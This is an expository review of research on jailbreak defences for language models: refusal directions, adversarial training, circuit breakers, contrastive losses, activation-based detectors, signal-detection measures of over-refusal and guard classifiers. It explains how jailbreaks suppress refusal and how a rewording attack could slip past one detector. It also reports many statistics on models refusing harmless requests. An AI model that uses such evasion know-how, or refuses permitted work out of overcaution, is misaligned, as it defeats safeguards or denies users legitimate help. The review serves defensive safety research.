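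*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that harmful and harmless activations in GPT-OSS were 5.01 standard deviations apart along the harmfulness direction. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between them would misclassify only about 0.6% of each. But the harmfulness direction had a cosine of just 0.16 with the direction that governed refusal, so the model's refusals made little use of this clear distinction. The four models tested didn't all show this pattern. In one, refusal depended on broader moral content instead of harm, and in another the result was unclear.

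*HARC* (2026) found the same split under three kinds of jailbreak and proposed training that ties the two directions together. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) found that models that also take images as input still separated openly harmful inputs from harmless ones when a jailbreak succeeded. In such cases, widening the gap between harmful and harmless activations would not help by itself, because the model already separates the two and complies anyway.

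### Where jailbreaks move activations

In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier studies disagreed about jailbreaks because they used too few examples, often about 100. They collected 32,507 prompts (harmless, harmful and seven kinds of jailbreak) and recorded the activation of the last token at each layer of one model, Vicuna-7B. In a two-dimensional plot, a straight line separated harmful from harmless prompts when there were 100 examples of each kind, but the two groups overlapped when there were 5,000.

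In their account, harmful prompts that the model refuses occupy a closed region, and jailbreaks move activations out of it. They call the edge of this region the safety boundary. To locate it, they shifted the activations of harmful prompts by a distance r in a random direction û:

a → a + r·û

With no shift, the model resisted more than 99% of the harmful prompts. As the shift distance r grew, this share fell slowly at first and then sharply within a narrow range (10 to 20 at the lowest layer). Gao and colleagues defined the boundary as the distance at which the share fell fastest. This distance was smallest in the low and middle layers, where jailbreaks also caused the largest shifts.

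Random shifts are a poor way to measure a margin because, as with image classifiers, they rarely point towards the nearest boundary. Vicuna may stop refusing at a point much closer than these distances suggest. A large random shift may also damage the model's computation in general. The overlap is uncertain too, because two groups that overlap in a two-dimensional plot can still be separable in the thousands of dimensions of the original activations.

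Gao and colleagues built a defence on this picture that needs no retraining. At selected layers, it replaces each value x in the activation with

α·tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ

where μ is the average value at that layer and α and β are constants. This pulls extreme values back towards the average and changes ordinary ones little. The model then resisted over 98% of jailbreaks on average, and its general abilities fell by less than 2%.

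### Refusing without the refusal direction

If jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction, developers can train a model to refuse without it. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) first tested whether jailbreaks work this way. Four kinds of attack shifted the activations of harmful requests roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When the researchers reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, most of the attacks stopped working.

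Their method, ReFAT, is a form of latent adversarial training that removes the refusal direction instead of searching for the worst change. It minimises the average of

−p·log P(refusal | x, direction removed) − (1 − p)·log P(refusal | x) − log P(helpful answer | ordinary request)

where x is a harmful request and p is how often training removes the direction. Because the direction changes as the model learns, ReFAT recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. This takes about 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per update, compared with 11 of each for CAT.

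These are the results for Llama-3-8B. The first three columns give attack success rates:

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 97.2% |
| Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 96.4% |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 96.6% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 98.0% |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 97.6% |

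ReFAT's largest advantage is against the change it was trained on, which is removing the refusal direction from the model's activations. Yu and colleagues justify training on this change by showing that, in the last few layers, it harmed safety more than the same change made with almost all of 99 random directions. Comparison with random directions is a weak test. The model also still failed when an attack got it to answer in Italian or in slang, which are very unlike the plain English instructions used to define the refusal direction.

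The last column is weak evidence about over-refusal because training included 150 other XSTest prompts and the judges were models built to detect harmful answers. According to their ratings, the latent-trained model answered far more of the prompts than Dékány and colleagues found for the same released model.

ReFAT has also done less well in other researchers' tests. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ReFAT's results could not be reliably reproduced, and instead tests DeepRefusal, a related method that removes the refusal direction at random layers and tokens and also trains on harmful openings. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, found that ReFAT cut PAIR's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 62.4% to 23.9%, but a stronger adaptive attack still succeeded 88.1%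 of the time, down from 91.8%. Refusals of harmless prompts from OR-Bench, another over-refusal test, rose from 10.0% to 29.2%.

### Moving harmful activations away

Circuit breakers act on the harmful answer rather than the request. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that many different prompts can lead to a harmful answer, but all of them must pass through similar activations while the model writes it. If training disrupts those activations, it shouldn't matter which attack was used. The loss is

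c₁·max(0, cos(h, h′)) on harmful text + c₂·‖h − h′‖₂ on ordinary text

where h is the original model's activation and h′ is the new one. The first term pushes each harmful activation until it is at right angles to its old position. The second holds ordinary activations in place. At the start, all the weight is on the first term, and by the end the two count equally.

For models that already refuse, the harmful text is often an answer without the request, so that the refusal doesn't interfere. The ordinary text includes conversations, XSTest prompts and, for Llama, examples of correct refusals.

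On Mistral-7B, the average success rate over direct requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, compared with 31.7% for R2D2. On Llama-3-8B, it fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. Conversation scores barely changed, but refusals of harmless messages from real conversations rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama. Protection carried over to new categories of harm mainly when they were close to those in training. In the comparisons with DAT and ASD, however, at least one attack worked on nearly every request.

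Nothing in this loss pushes harmful activations away from harmless ones, only away from where they used to be. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, added the missing part with a triplet loss, a method first used for recognising faces. It compares three points, an anchor a, a positive p that should be near it and a negative n that should be far from it:

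max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

Here d is a distance and m a margin. The loss is zero once the negative is at least m further from the anchor than the positive is. Simko and colleagues use it twice:

- **Harmful requests:** each new activation should be near the average of the new harmful activations and far from its own old position.
- **Harmless requests:** each new activation should be near its own old position and far from the average of the new harmful activations.

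A third term penalises changes in the model's predictions on harmless text.

As an example in two dimensions, suppose two harmful requests start at (1, 0) and (2, 0), a harmless one stays at (0, 1) throughout, and the margin is 2. The table compares three arrangements, using straight-line distance for the triplet losses and averaging over the two harmful requests:

| Harmful requests at | Circuit-breaker loss | Triplet loss, harmful | Triplet loss, harmless |
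|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (2, 0) | 1 | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| Both at (0, 1) | 0 | 0.29 | 2 |
| Both at (0, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, both harmful requests are at right angles to their old positions, so the circuit-breaker loss is zero. But they are now at the same point as the harmless request. The harmless triplet loss is 0 − 0 + 2 = 2, so training continues. In the third row, the harmful requests are 3 away from the harmless request, and every loss is zero. Real activations are unlikely to coincide like this, but the circuit-breaker loss would not prevent it.

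Plain harmful requests are easy training examples because most chatbots already refuse them, so Simko and colleagues also trained on hard negatives, which are harmful examples whose activations closely resemble those of harmless ones. They inserted a small attack network at a random layer and trained it to change the activations so that the model gave harmful answers.

These are the attack success rates on Llama-3-8B. The columns for embedding attacks show the verdicts of two judges on the same 41 requests:

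| Defence | GCG | Embedding attack, HarmBench judge | Embedding attack, StrongREJECT judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.3% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 2.9% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| Triplet | 0% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Triplet with hard negatives | 0% | 75.6% | 4.9% |

The HarmBench judge often counts an answer as harmful because of its first few words, even if the rest is nonsense, so the true rates are probably closer to those in the last column. The triplet loss clearly improved on circuit breakers. The benefit of hard negatives is much less certain, since they gave a gain of three requests under one judge and a loss of four under the other.

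General knowledge and arithmetic scores stayed within about one point of the original model's. Those tests contain no harmless requests that look harmful, which a model is most likely to misclassify when it learns to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Borderline requests

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, concentrated on these requests, such as a question about how a drug damages the body. They found that after circuit breaking and three other kinds of safety training, the activations of some borderline requests were mixed in with harmful ones. X-Boundary keeps both terms of the circuit-breaker loss and adds a separation term:

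max(0, cos(h′ of a refusal, h of a borderline answer))

This term pushes the activations for refusals of harmful requests away from those for helpful answers to borderline requests. Lu and colleagues use refusals because the other two terms already move most harmful activations towards those of refusals. The helpful answers are responses to 500 prompts from OR-Bench. They are also included in the ordinary text, and training keeps the activations for that text from changing.

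They tested the models on ActorAttack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. Adding one ingredient at a time to Qwen2.5-7B shows what each contributes. The last three columns give refusals of harmless prompts:

| Training | ActorAttack succeeds | XSTest | PHTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Circuit breakers, single-turn data | 63.0% | 9.2% | 14.7% | 6.7% |
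| Multi-turn data added | 15.5% | 20.4% | 43.7% | 34.0% |
| Borderline answers added | 15.5% | 18.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| Separation term added (X-Boundary) | 17.5% | 10.4% | 15.0% | 5.3% |

The protection against attacks came from the multi-turn data. Adding the separation term didn't improve it, and ActorAttack succeeded slightly more often. Separation did reduce wrong refusals, by almost ten points on average on the three tests whose prompts came from a different source than the training data (one of them, OKTest, isn't in the table). X-Boundary kept nearly all of the robustness of circuit breakers while refusing far fewer harmless requests. This is progress in telling requests apart, but it shows that separation and robustness can have different causes.

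*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses a contrastive loss to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that the model refuses. It also keeps the training updates for those harmless prompts from following the directions that strengthen refusal.

Yi and colleagues tried to correct borderline cases after training. Their method, LATPC, starts like ReFAT but removes only part of the refusal direction:

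h → h − λ·(M ⊙ D)

D is the average difference between harmful and harmless activations, and λ sets the strength of the change. M keeps the dimensions where the difference varies least and sets the others to zero (⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry). If three pairs of requests differ by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in one dimension and by 3, −2 and 2 in another, the average difference is 1 in both, but it varies much less in the first. The training loss is a weighted sum of −log P(refusal) under this change and −log P(good answer) on ordinary text.

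This training widened the gap between harmful and harmless requests, making them easier to separate. But it also moved harmless requests that look harmful from the harmless group into the space between the two. Without correction, Llama-3-8B became much more cautious, refusing 52.3% of such prompts.

The correction, called calibration, happens while the model is in use. At each layer, a linear classifier estimates the probability that a request is harmless but looks harmful, sigmoid(w·h + b). If this exceeds a low limit P₀, calibration moves the activation along w by

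δ = (log(P₀/(1 − P₀)) − w·h − b) / ‖w‖

which is just far enough to bring the probability down to P₀. For example, if w has length 2, w·h + b is 3 and P₀ is 0.01, then δ is (−4.6 − 3)/2 = −3.8.

Calibration lowered over-refusal on Llama to 36.2% in one of the paper's tables and 26.2% in another, compared with 10.0% for the original model. The calibrating examples came from the same collection as the test prompts, so the improvement may be smaller on other prompts. On Mistral-7B, over-refusal fell from 83.1% to 45.0%, but the strongest attack's success rate rose from 10.7% to 26.4%. This trade-off is usual because moving activations towards the harmless group can also help an attacker.

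On Llama, the same attack's success rate fell from 67.9% to 13.8%, which is surprising for a correction meant to reduce refusals. The result may also depend on the test, since the attack succeeded against the same calibrated model on 63.0% of requests from AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests.

### Why a wide gap doesn't guarantee robustness

Image classifiers can separate ordinary photographs well and still fail under attack. Robustness depends both on how far apart two groups of activations are on ordinary inputs and on how far an attack can move them.

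Training that moves the activations for harmful and harmless requests further apart can still make a model easier to attack if it also makes activations more sensitive to changes in the input. Suppose the averages of the two groups are 10 apart, with the boundary halfway between them. An attack that moves an average activation by 3 fails because the boundary is 5 away. If training increases the separation to 30 but the same attack now moves the activation by 18, it can cross the boundary, which is 15 away. More generally, if changing an input by a distance ε moves its activation by at most Kε, an activation at distance g from the boundary is guaranteed to stay on the same side only if the input changes by less than g/K. For text, we usually know neither K nor a suitable way to measure the distance between prompts.

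The measured gap also depends on which harmless prompts researchers choose. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes a jailbreak detector based on the uncertainty of next-token predictions computed from the model's inner layers. It separated harmful prompts well from everyday conversations, but less well from harmless prompts about crime or drugs. *TERM* (2026) used a different measure of uncertainty and compared harmful prompts first with school arithmetic problems and then with harmless instructions. With the harmless instructions, the measure separated the two groups no better than chance in many layers. Much of an apparent gap between harmful and harmless requests can therefore come from differences in topic or style.

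In a better test, Simko and colleagues translated harmful texts and randomly capitalised their letters, then measured how far each defence moved the activations of the altered versions relative to the originals. For the altered version that moved least, this ratio averaged 0.63 with circuit breakers and 0.80 with triplets and hard negatives. This suggests that the triplet defence generalises better to other forms of the same text, but these changes are much milder than an attack designed against the model.

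An activation's position seems to be related to robustness. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) kept the attack fixed and varied only irrelevant context. The attack's success rate correlated with the model's position along a refusal-related axis, though the study doesn't establish that the position was the cause.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, recount how later adaptive tests defeated several defences based on activations, including circuit breakers. They propose a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification, which checks a prompt for signs of an attack instead of retraining the model. It measures the cosine between the activations and the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, giving a list f of 15 numbers. It then computes how unusual the list is:

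√((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance, where μ is the average list for normal prompts and Σ describes how its values usually vary together. If the values vary independently, the distance measures each value's deviation from the average in standard deviations. Suppose a prompt differs from the average in only two values, by 0.06 and 0.08, and each normally has a standard deviation of 0.02. The deviations are then 3 and 4 standard deviations, so the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

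The method treats both harmless prompts and plain harmful ones as normal, since the model can be left to refuse the harmful ones. It looks for lists that fit neither group, and needs no examples of jailbreaks. It ranked attack prompts above normal ones 99% of the time. When Derya and Sunar attacked it with full knowledge of how it works, their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation.

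They attribute this to a conflict between getting a harmful answer and evading the check, because suppressing the refusal direction enough to get the answer tends to leave an unusual pattern across the layers. But their attacks add tokens to a request, as GCG does. If someone instead rewords a harmful request so that the model represents it as harmless at every layer, the request's 15 numbers will look normal and the check won't flag it.

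## Over-refusal: better discrimination or a stricter threshold

Attack success rates fall both when a model gets better at recognising harmful requests and when it just refuses more readily. To tell these changes apart, we also need to know how often the model refuses harmless requests.

### Measuring discrimination and threshold separately

In signal detection theory, an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence for it exceeds a threshold. Applied to refusal, the theory treats the model as scoring each request by how harmful it seems and refusing if the score is high enough. Harmful requests usually score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups' scores overlap. Discrimination is how far apart the two groups' scores are, and the threshold is the score at which refusal begins.

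Nobody can observe this score directly, but we can estimate both quantities from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

where z is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function, written Φ⁻¹ in the formula for randomized smoothing. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines d′ as the distance between the two groups in units of their spread, and c as the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls c the refusal threshold. A lower c means that the model refuses more of everything.

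Three imaginary models illustrate the difference:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 | 0.22 |
| B | 98% | 47% | 2.05 + 0.08 = 2.13 | −0.99 |
| C | 98% | 10% | 2.05 + 1.28 = 3.34 | −0.39 |

B is no better than A at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one with probability Φ(d′/√2), which is 93% for A and B and 99% for C. Lowering A's threshold by 1.2 standard deviations would produce B's results without teaching the model anything, but no change of threshold would produce C's. A test with only harmful requests would not reveal this difference between B and C, because they do equally well on it, while A does much worse.

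A refusal rate of 0% or 100% would make d′ infinite, so researchers usually add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the total number of requests. Refusing 100 out of 100 harmful requests then counts as 99.5%, with a z of 2.58, while refusing 1,000 out of 1,000 gives a z of 3.29. When a model makes almost no mistakes, d′ therefore depends partly on the size of the test.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used these measures to test the effect of telling a model how careful to be. They gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. All 13 had a lower threshold when told to prioritise refusing unsafe requests (average c = 0.30) than when told to prioritise answering (average c = 0.55). Few of the differences in d′ were clear, and their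 direction varied from model to model.

More detailed instructions had a similar effect. Replacing a vague instruction with explicit rules and a default for doubtful cases lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ went from 2.36 to 2.41, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A model with these average values would go from refusing about 75% of harmful requests to about 80%, and from refusing 4.6% of harmless ones to 5.8%.

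Discrimination varied much more between models than between prompts, so it seems to depend mainly on training. However, the three proprietary models received only 28 to 30 requests each, which makes their individual scores unreliable. Here d′ measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whether it recognises them as harmful, so a model that represents a request as harmful but answers it anyway gets a low d′.

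### What adversarial training does to harmless requests

XSTest, which has 250 handwritten harmless prompts, identifies models' reactions to particular words as a main cause of false refusals, according to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026). It also has 200 harmful prompts for contrast, but most studies of adversarial training report results only for the harmless ones.

In the tests by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, the original Qwen2.5-14B answered 84.0% of the harmless prompts. After Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), which trains on generated requests, it answered 50.0%. After Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD), which corrects the model's own harmful answers, it answered 31.2%. The refusal rates varied widely by type of prompt:

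| Type of harmless prompt | Original | DAT | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 0% | 76% | 92% |
| Homonyms, such as killing a computer process | 8% | 20% | 68% |
| Figurative language | 4% | 28% | 64% |
| Historical events | 0% | 56% | 44% |
| Privacy, fictional | 72% | 88% | 84% |
| Privacy, public | 8% | 8% | 16% |

Each type has only 25 prompts, so one prompt changes the refusal rate by four percentage points. Even so, a lower threshold alone can't explain the pattern. It would raise refusals most among the prompts that the original model had been closest to refusing. Instead, refusals of definitions rose from 0% to 92%, while refusals of prompts about fictional privacy, which the original model had refused by far the most often, rose only from 72% to 84%. Training must also have changed how the model ranks requests by harmfulness, and made that ranking worse for definitions.

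Nearly all of ASD's refusals were indirect. In one case, the model said it was inappropriate to end a Python process, then gave the commands for doing it. So users would get useful information somewhat more often than 31.2% suggests, though they would still get an unjustified warning.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also tested training without harmless conversations. After one round of ASD, Llama-3-8B answered 75.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts if the training data included such conversations and 0% if it did not. With ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, the figures were 40.4% and 1.2%. Harmless examples were essential, but they did not prevent over-refusal as training continued. After three rounds of fine-tuning with harmless examples, no attack succeeded on the training requests, but the model answered only 3.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, a problem that measuring attack success alone would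 have missed.

Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones was not enough to prevent over-refusal either. In the main Llama run, these prompts made up 500 of the 1,000 harmless examples, but the finished ASD model answered only 44.0% of XSTest, down from 80.0%.

### Comparing models at equal compliance

The published results can't be used to calculate d′ for these models, because the harmful requests come from JailbreakBench and the harmless ones from XSTest, and the two sets differ in topic and difficulty. The test procedures differ too. An attacker gets up to a thousand or so attempts at each harmful request with each method, and a single success counts as a failure of the model, whereas each harmless prompt is sent once, with no attack.

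Computing d′ from these attack success rates gives misleading results. The best-of-attacks success rate against the original Qwen model was 100%. If we counted this as a hit rate of zero, d′ would be about −1.6, which would imply that the model refused harmless requests more readily than harmful ones. A failed attack also isn't always a refusal, since a model may produce broken text.

Comparing models that answer the same share of harmless prompts avoids most of these problems. If one of them resists far more attacks, the reason can't be that it refuses more harmless prompts of that kind. Hu and colleagues' versions of Llama-3-8B trained with continuous adversarial training (CAT) and with DAT both answered 46.4% of XSTest, but the best-of-attacks rate was 88% for CAT and 36% for DAT.

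The DAT experiments also varied the penalty for changing ordinary answers and the number of attack steps, producing a curve for each method that shows the trade-off between robustness and XSTest compliance. DAT's curve was above those of CAT and MixAT throughout. When tuned to answer almost as many harmless prompts as the original model, DAT was still about as robust as the earlier methods. The advantage of training on the most successful generated requests also held at equal compliance.

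This is much better evidence than an attack success rate alone, but the curve measures robustness only against Inpainting, the attack most like DAT's training data. It also lacks an important comparison with the original model under a stricter system prompt. Without it, we know that DAT is more robust than CAT at the same level of over-refusal, but not how much of that robustness a simple instruction could have achieved.

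The results from Akhondzadeh and colleagues allow a few comparisons of the same kind:

| Model and defence | Harmless prompts answered | Best-of-attacks rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 42.4% | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B, ASD | 44.0% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 50.0% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASD | 31.2% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT then ASD | 35.2% | 1% |

On Llama, ASD resisted far more of these attacks than DAT at almost the same level of compliance, although it had trained on more of the attack types. On Qwen, some or all of its lead over DAT may come from refusing more. Using DAT and then ASD improved both robustness and compliance over ASD alone, so the combination's advantage on these tests doesn't come from refusing more. Akhondzadeh and colleagues call for a full curve of robustness against helpfulness, which would settle the comparison on Qwen.

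Comparisons at equal compliance are only valid within a single study. Hu and colleagues report that the original Llama-3-8B answered 66.0% of XSTest, while Akhondzadeh and colleagues report 80.0% and Dékány and colleagues report 98.0%. These gaps are as large as many of the reported effects of training, and probably come mostly from differences in how each group judged partial answers.

### Harmless words that become triggers

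Models may over-refuse because they learn to associate the harmless parts of harmful requests with refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give the example of a request for help creating a video of fake customer testimonials. Only the deception is harmful, but the request also contains "can you help me" and "create a video". Training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so these phrases can become refusal triggers.

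To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harmful intent while changing as little else as possible. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. They then trained a version of Llama-3-8B whose refusals had mostly been removed. It refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests before training and 71.4% after training on refusals together with general harmless instructions.

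GPT-4o also rephrased these harmless requests to be progressively less like the originals. The trained model refused 70.6% of the closest versions, 64.3% of the intermediate ones, and 45.4% of the most distant. We would expect this decline if particular cues caused the refusals, but the most distant versions were also vaguer and may have seemed less risky. Even 45.4% is very high for harmless requests, so the model must also have learned a general tendency to refuse.

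If triggers cause the problem, harmless training examples should contain the same cues. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general instructions with 248 examples based on the rewritten requests. They measured the effect on JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones in a matching format, so we can estimate d′ from their results:

| Training of Llama-3-8B | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Approximate d′ |
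|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 20% | 10% | 0.4 |
| Fine-tuning, general harmless examples | 100% | 96% | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuning, matched harmless examples | 97% | 56% | 1.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, general harmless examples | 100% | 67% | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, matched harmless examples | 95% | 18% | 2.5 |

The estimates are rough, especially where the model refused every harmful request, and a keyword search identified refusals. Fine-tuning with general examples mostly taught the model to refuse indiscriminately, and it refused 95.8% of a set of school arithmetic problems. Matched examples reduced that to 1.0% and improved discrimination. The model still refused 56% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests after fine-tuning, compared with 10% before, although Xue and colleagues write that their method brought refusals below the original level. The training method also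 mattered, since reinforcement learning with general examples gave a higher d′ than fine-tuning with matched ones.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* explains how this association could spread during training. Take a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. Let g_refuse be the gradient for teaching the model to refuse it, g_answer the gradient for teaching it to answer, and ḡ the average gradient from harmful training examples. One small training step of size η on the harmful examples changes log P(refusal) − log P(answer) for the harmless request by about

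η · (g_refuse − g_answer) · ḡ

This is positive whenever the harmful examples push the weights more toward refusing the request than toward answering it, as they did in measurements on Llama-2-7B. The gradients from harmful examples were also very similar to one another, so their effects added up over many steps.

The same paper's contrastive training, described in the previous section, raised XSTest compliance on Gemma-7B from 69.8% to 92.0% and the share of JailbreakBench requests handled safely from 90% to 97%. A change of threshold could not have reduced both kinds of error. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 500 examples also reduced both, reaching 80.9% on XSTest and 96% on JailbreakBench, so the choice of data explains part of the improvement. The training data included some XSTest prompts, but compliance also rose from 64.0% to 87.3% on OKTest, which was not used in training.

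### Pairs that share a topic and differ in intent

A more direct way to teach a model a boundary is to give it examples from both sides. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) did this for political persuasion in *Safety for Whom?*. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for propaganda and manipulation but keep answering factual questions about the same elections and policies.

Their method, boundary-aware self-distillation, uses the model's own answers as training data:

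1. Generate harmful political requests and have the model answer them with an added instruction to refuse.
2. Keep the answers that a separate classifier accepts as refusals, and train the model to give them without the instruction.
3. Turn harmful requests into pairs, each with a harmful paraphrase and a harmless request on the same topic.
4. Train on the harmless requests too, with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions.

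Training on refusals alone reduced unsafe answers but also made the model refuse many harmless requests. In one version, unsafe answers on three general collections of harmful requests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, even though all the training requests were political. But refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 2% to 74%.

To isolate the effect of the pairs, the researchers added about 5,000 of the harmless halves to another training run and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs:

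| Training | Harmful halves refused | Harmless halves refused | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without paired harmless examples | 91.9% | 32.9% | 1.8 |
| With paired harmless examples | 87.7% | 4.2% | 2.9 |

The model became slightly more willing to answer harmful requests. But if only its threshold had moved, lowering false refusals to 4.2% would have cut refusals of harmful requests to about 54%. Training on the pairs therefore improved discrimination considerably. Because both requests in a pair share a topic, the model can't have told them apart just by recognising political subjects.

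The source of the harmless answers also affected refusals. In one comparison, replacing another model's answers to general harmless requests with Qwen's own verified answers reduced XSTest refusals from 15.2% to 5.2%. Unsafe answers became a little more common, so some of this improvement may come from a looser threshold rather than better discrimination.

These results cover one topic and mostly one model. The same process generated the training and test pairs, and López-Ávila and colleagues had not fully checked the two sets for near-duplicates. The improvement may be smaller on requests that people write.

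### A small set of borderline examples

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a general training set of only 2,400 examples, half harmful and half harmless. To choose the harmful ones, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, such as one for financial fraud. They looked for features active more often in harmful requests than in ordinary ones. A program then repeatedly picked the request that added the most new features per word, so a small set would cover many kinds of harm.

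For the harmless half, a language model rewrote prompts to sound more dangerous until a guard classifier flagged them. The same model also checked that the prompts were still harmless and revised any that were not. An expert reviewed 200 of the results and accepted 91%.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on this set and on two much larger ones, then averaged the results over several tests. Their overall score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where R is the share of harmful requests that got no unsafe answer and P is the share of harmless requests that the model didn't refuse. The last column estimates d′ from the same averages:

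| Training data | No unsafe answer | Harmless refused | F1 | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected set, both halves (2,400) | 95.6% | 27.7% | 82.3 | 2.3 |
| Harmful examples only (2,400) | 97.9% | 56.5% | 60.3 | 1.9 |
| Harmless examples only (2,400) | 72.6% | 18.1% | 77.0 | 1.5 |
| TRIDENT-Edge (19,000) | 98.0% | 49.2% | 67.0 | 2.1 |
| WildJailbreak (262,000) | 89.3% | 28.5% | 79.4 | 1.8 |

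The most useful comparison is among the first three rows. Combining the two halves gives a d′ of 2.3, but it should give a value between 1.5 and 1.9 if the halves only moved the threshold in opposite directions. The higher value suggests that the model learns more about the boundary when it sees examples from both sides.

The selected set's advantage over TRIDENT-Edge, which contains only harmful requests, is much less impressive than the F1 scores suggest. On a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, the selected set had an F1 of 87.1 and TRIDENT-Edge had 74.0, but their d′ values were about 2.3 and 2.2, so most of the 13-point lead came from a less strict threshold. F1 is higher when a model balances its two kinds of error, which may be what a developer wants, but it can rise a great deal without the model getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The lead over WildJailbreak is more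 likely to reflect better discrimination, since the selected set's d′ was about half a point higher on both models. All these estimates are approximate, because they combine averages from different collections and a safe answer isn't always a refusal.

Neither Li and colleagues nor López-Ávila and colleagues tested against an attacker who adapts to the trained model, though Li and colleagues did include fixed jailbreak prompts. Their improvements in discrimination have therefore been shown only for fixed requests. Work on adversarial training includes extensive testing against attacks but few harmless examples from near the boundary. The ASD run on Llama comes closest to combining the two approaches, but its harmless look-alikes were general and not matched in topic to the harmful requests.

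## Separate classifiers that screen a language model's inputs and outputs

The training methods described so far change the chatbot. Developers can also leave it unchanged and add a guard classifier, a separate model or probe that screens the chatbot's inputs, outputs or activations and blocks whatever looks harmful.

A guard classifier has more in common with an image classifier than a chatbot does. Its training examples are texts labelled "harmful" or "harmless", and it gives each new text a score z. It flags the text if

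σ(z) > τ

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the score to a probability and τ is the threshold. With a chatbot, we can only estimate discrimination and threshold from its refusals. With a guard classifier, developers can read the score directly and make the system stricter or more lenient by changing τ, without retraining. But perturbation budgets and certified margins are as hard to define for texts as before.

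### Training from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the guard classifiers that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They train them as follows:

1. Write a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
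2. Have a language model without refusal training write requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Make altered versions that keep the meaning, for example by translating them, paraphrasing them or applying known jailbreaking techniques.
4. Have the language model write further attacks, based on descriptions of known techniques.
5. Train the classifiers on all of this plus a large pool of ordinary harmless text.

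One classifier checks the user's request. Another estimates at every token, as the chatbot generates its answer, whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop the answer partway through.

This differs from min-max training, which keeps searching for the attacks that work best against the current weights. Here, another language model writes the altered texts from general descriptions, whether or not the classifier currently gets them wrong. Dékány and colleagues found that preparing all the attacks in advance made adversarial training of chatbots much less effective. However, translations and paraphrases cover changes that a search over small embedding changes misses, and Sharma and colleagues found that adding more kinds of alteration generally made the classifiers more robust. The attacks change only between versions, when people attack the finished system and the developers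 build a better one.

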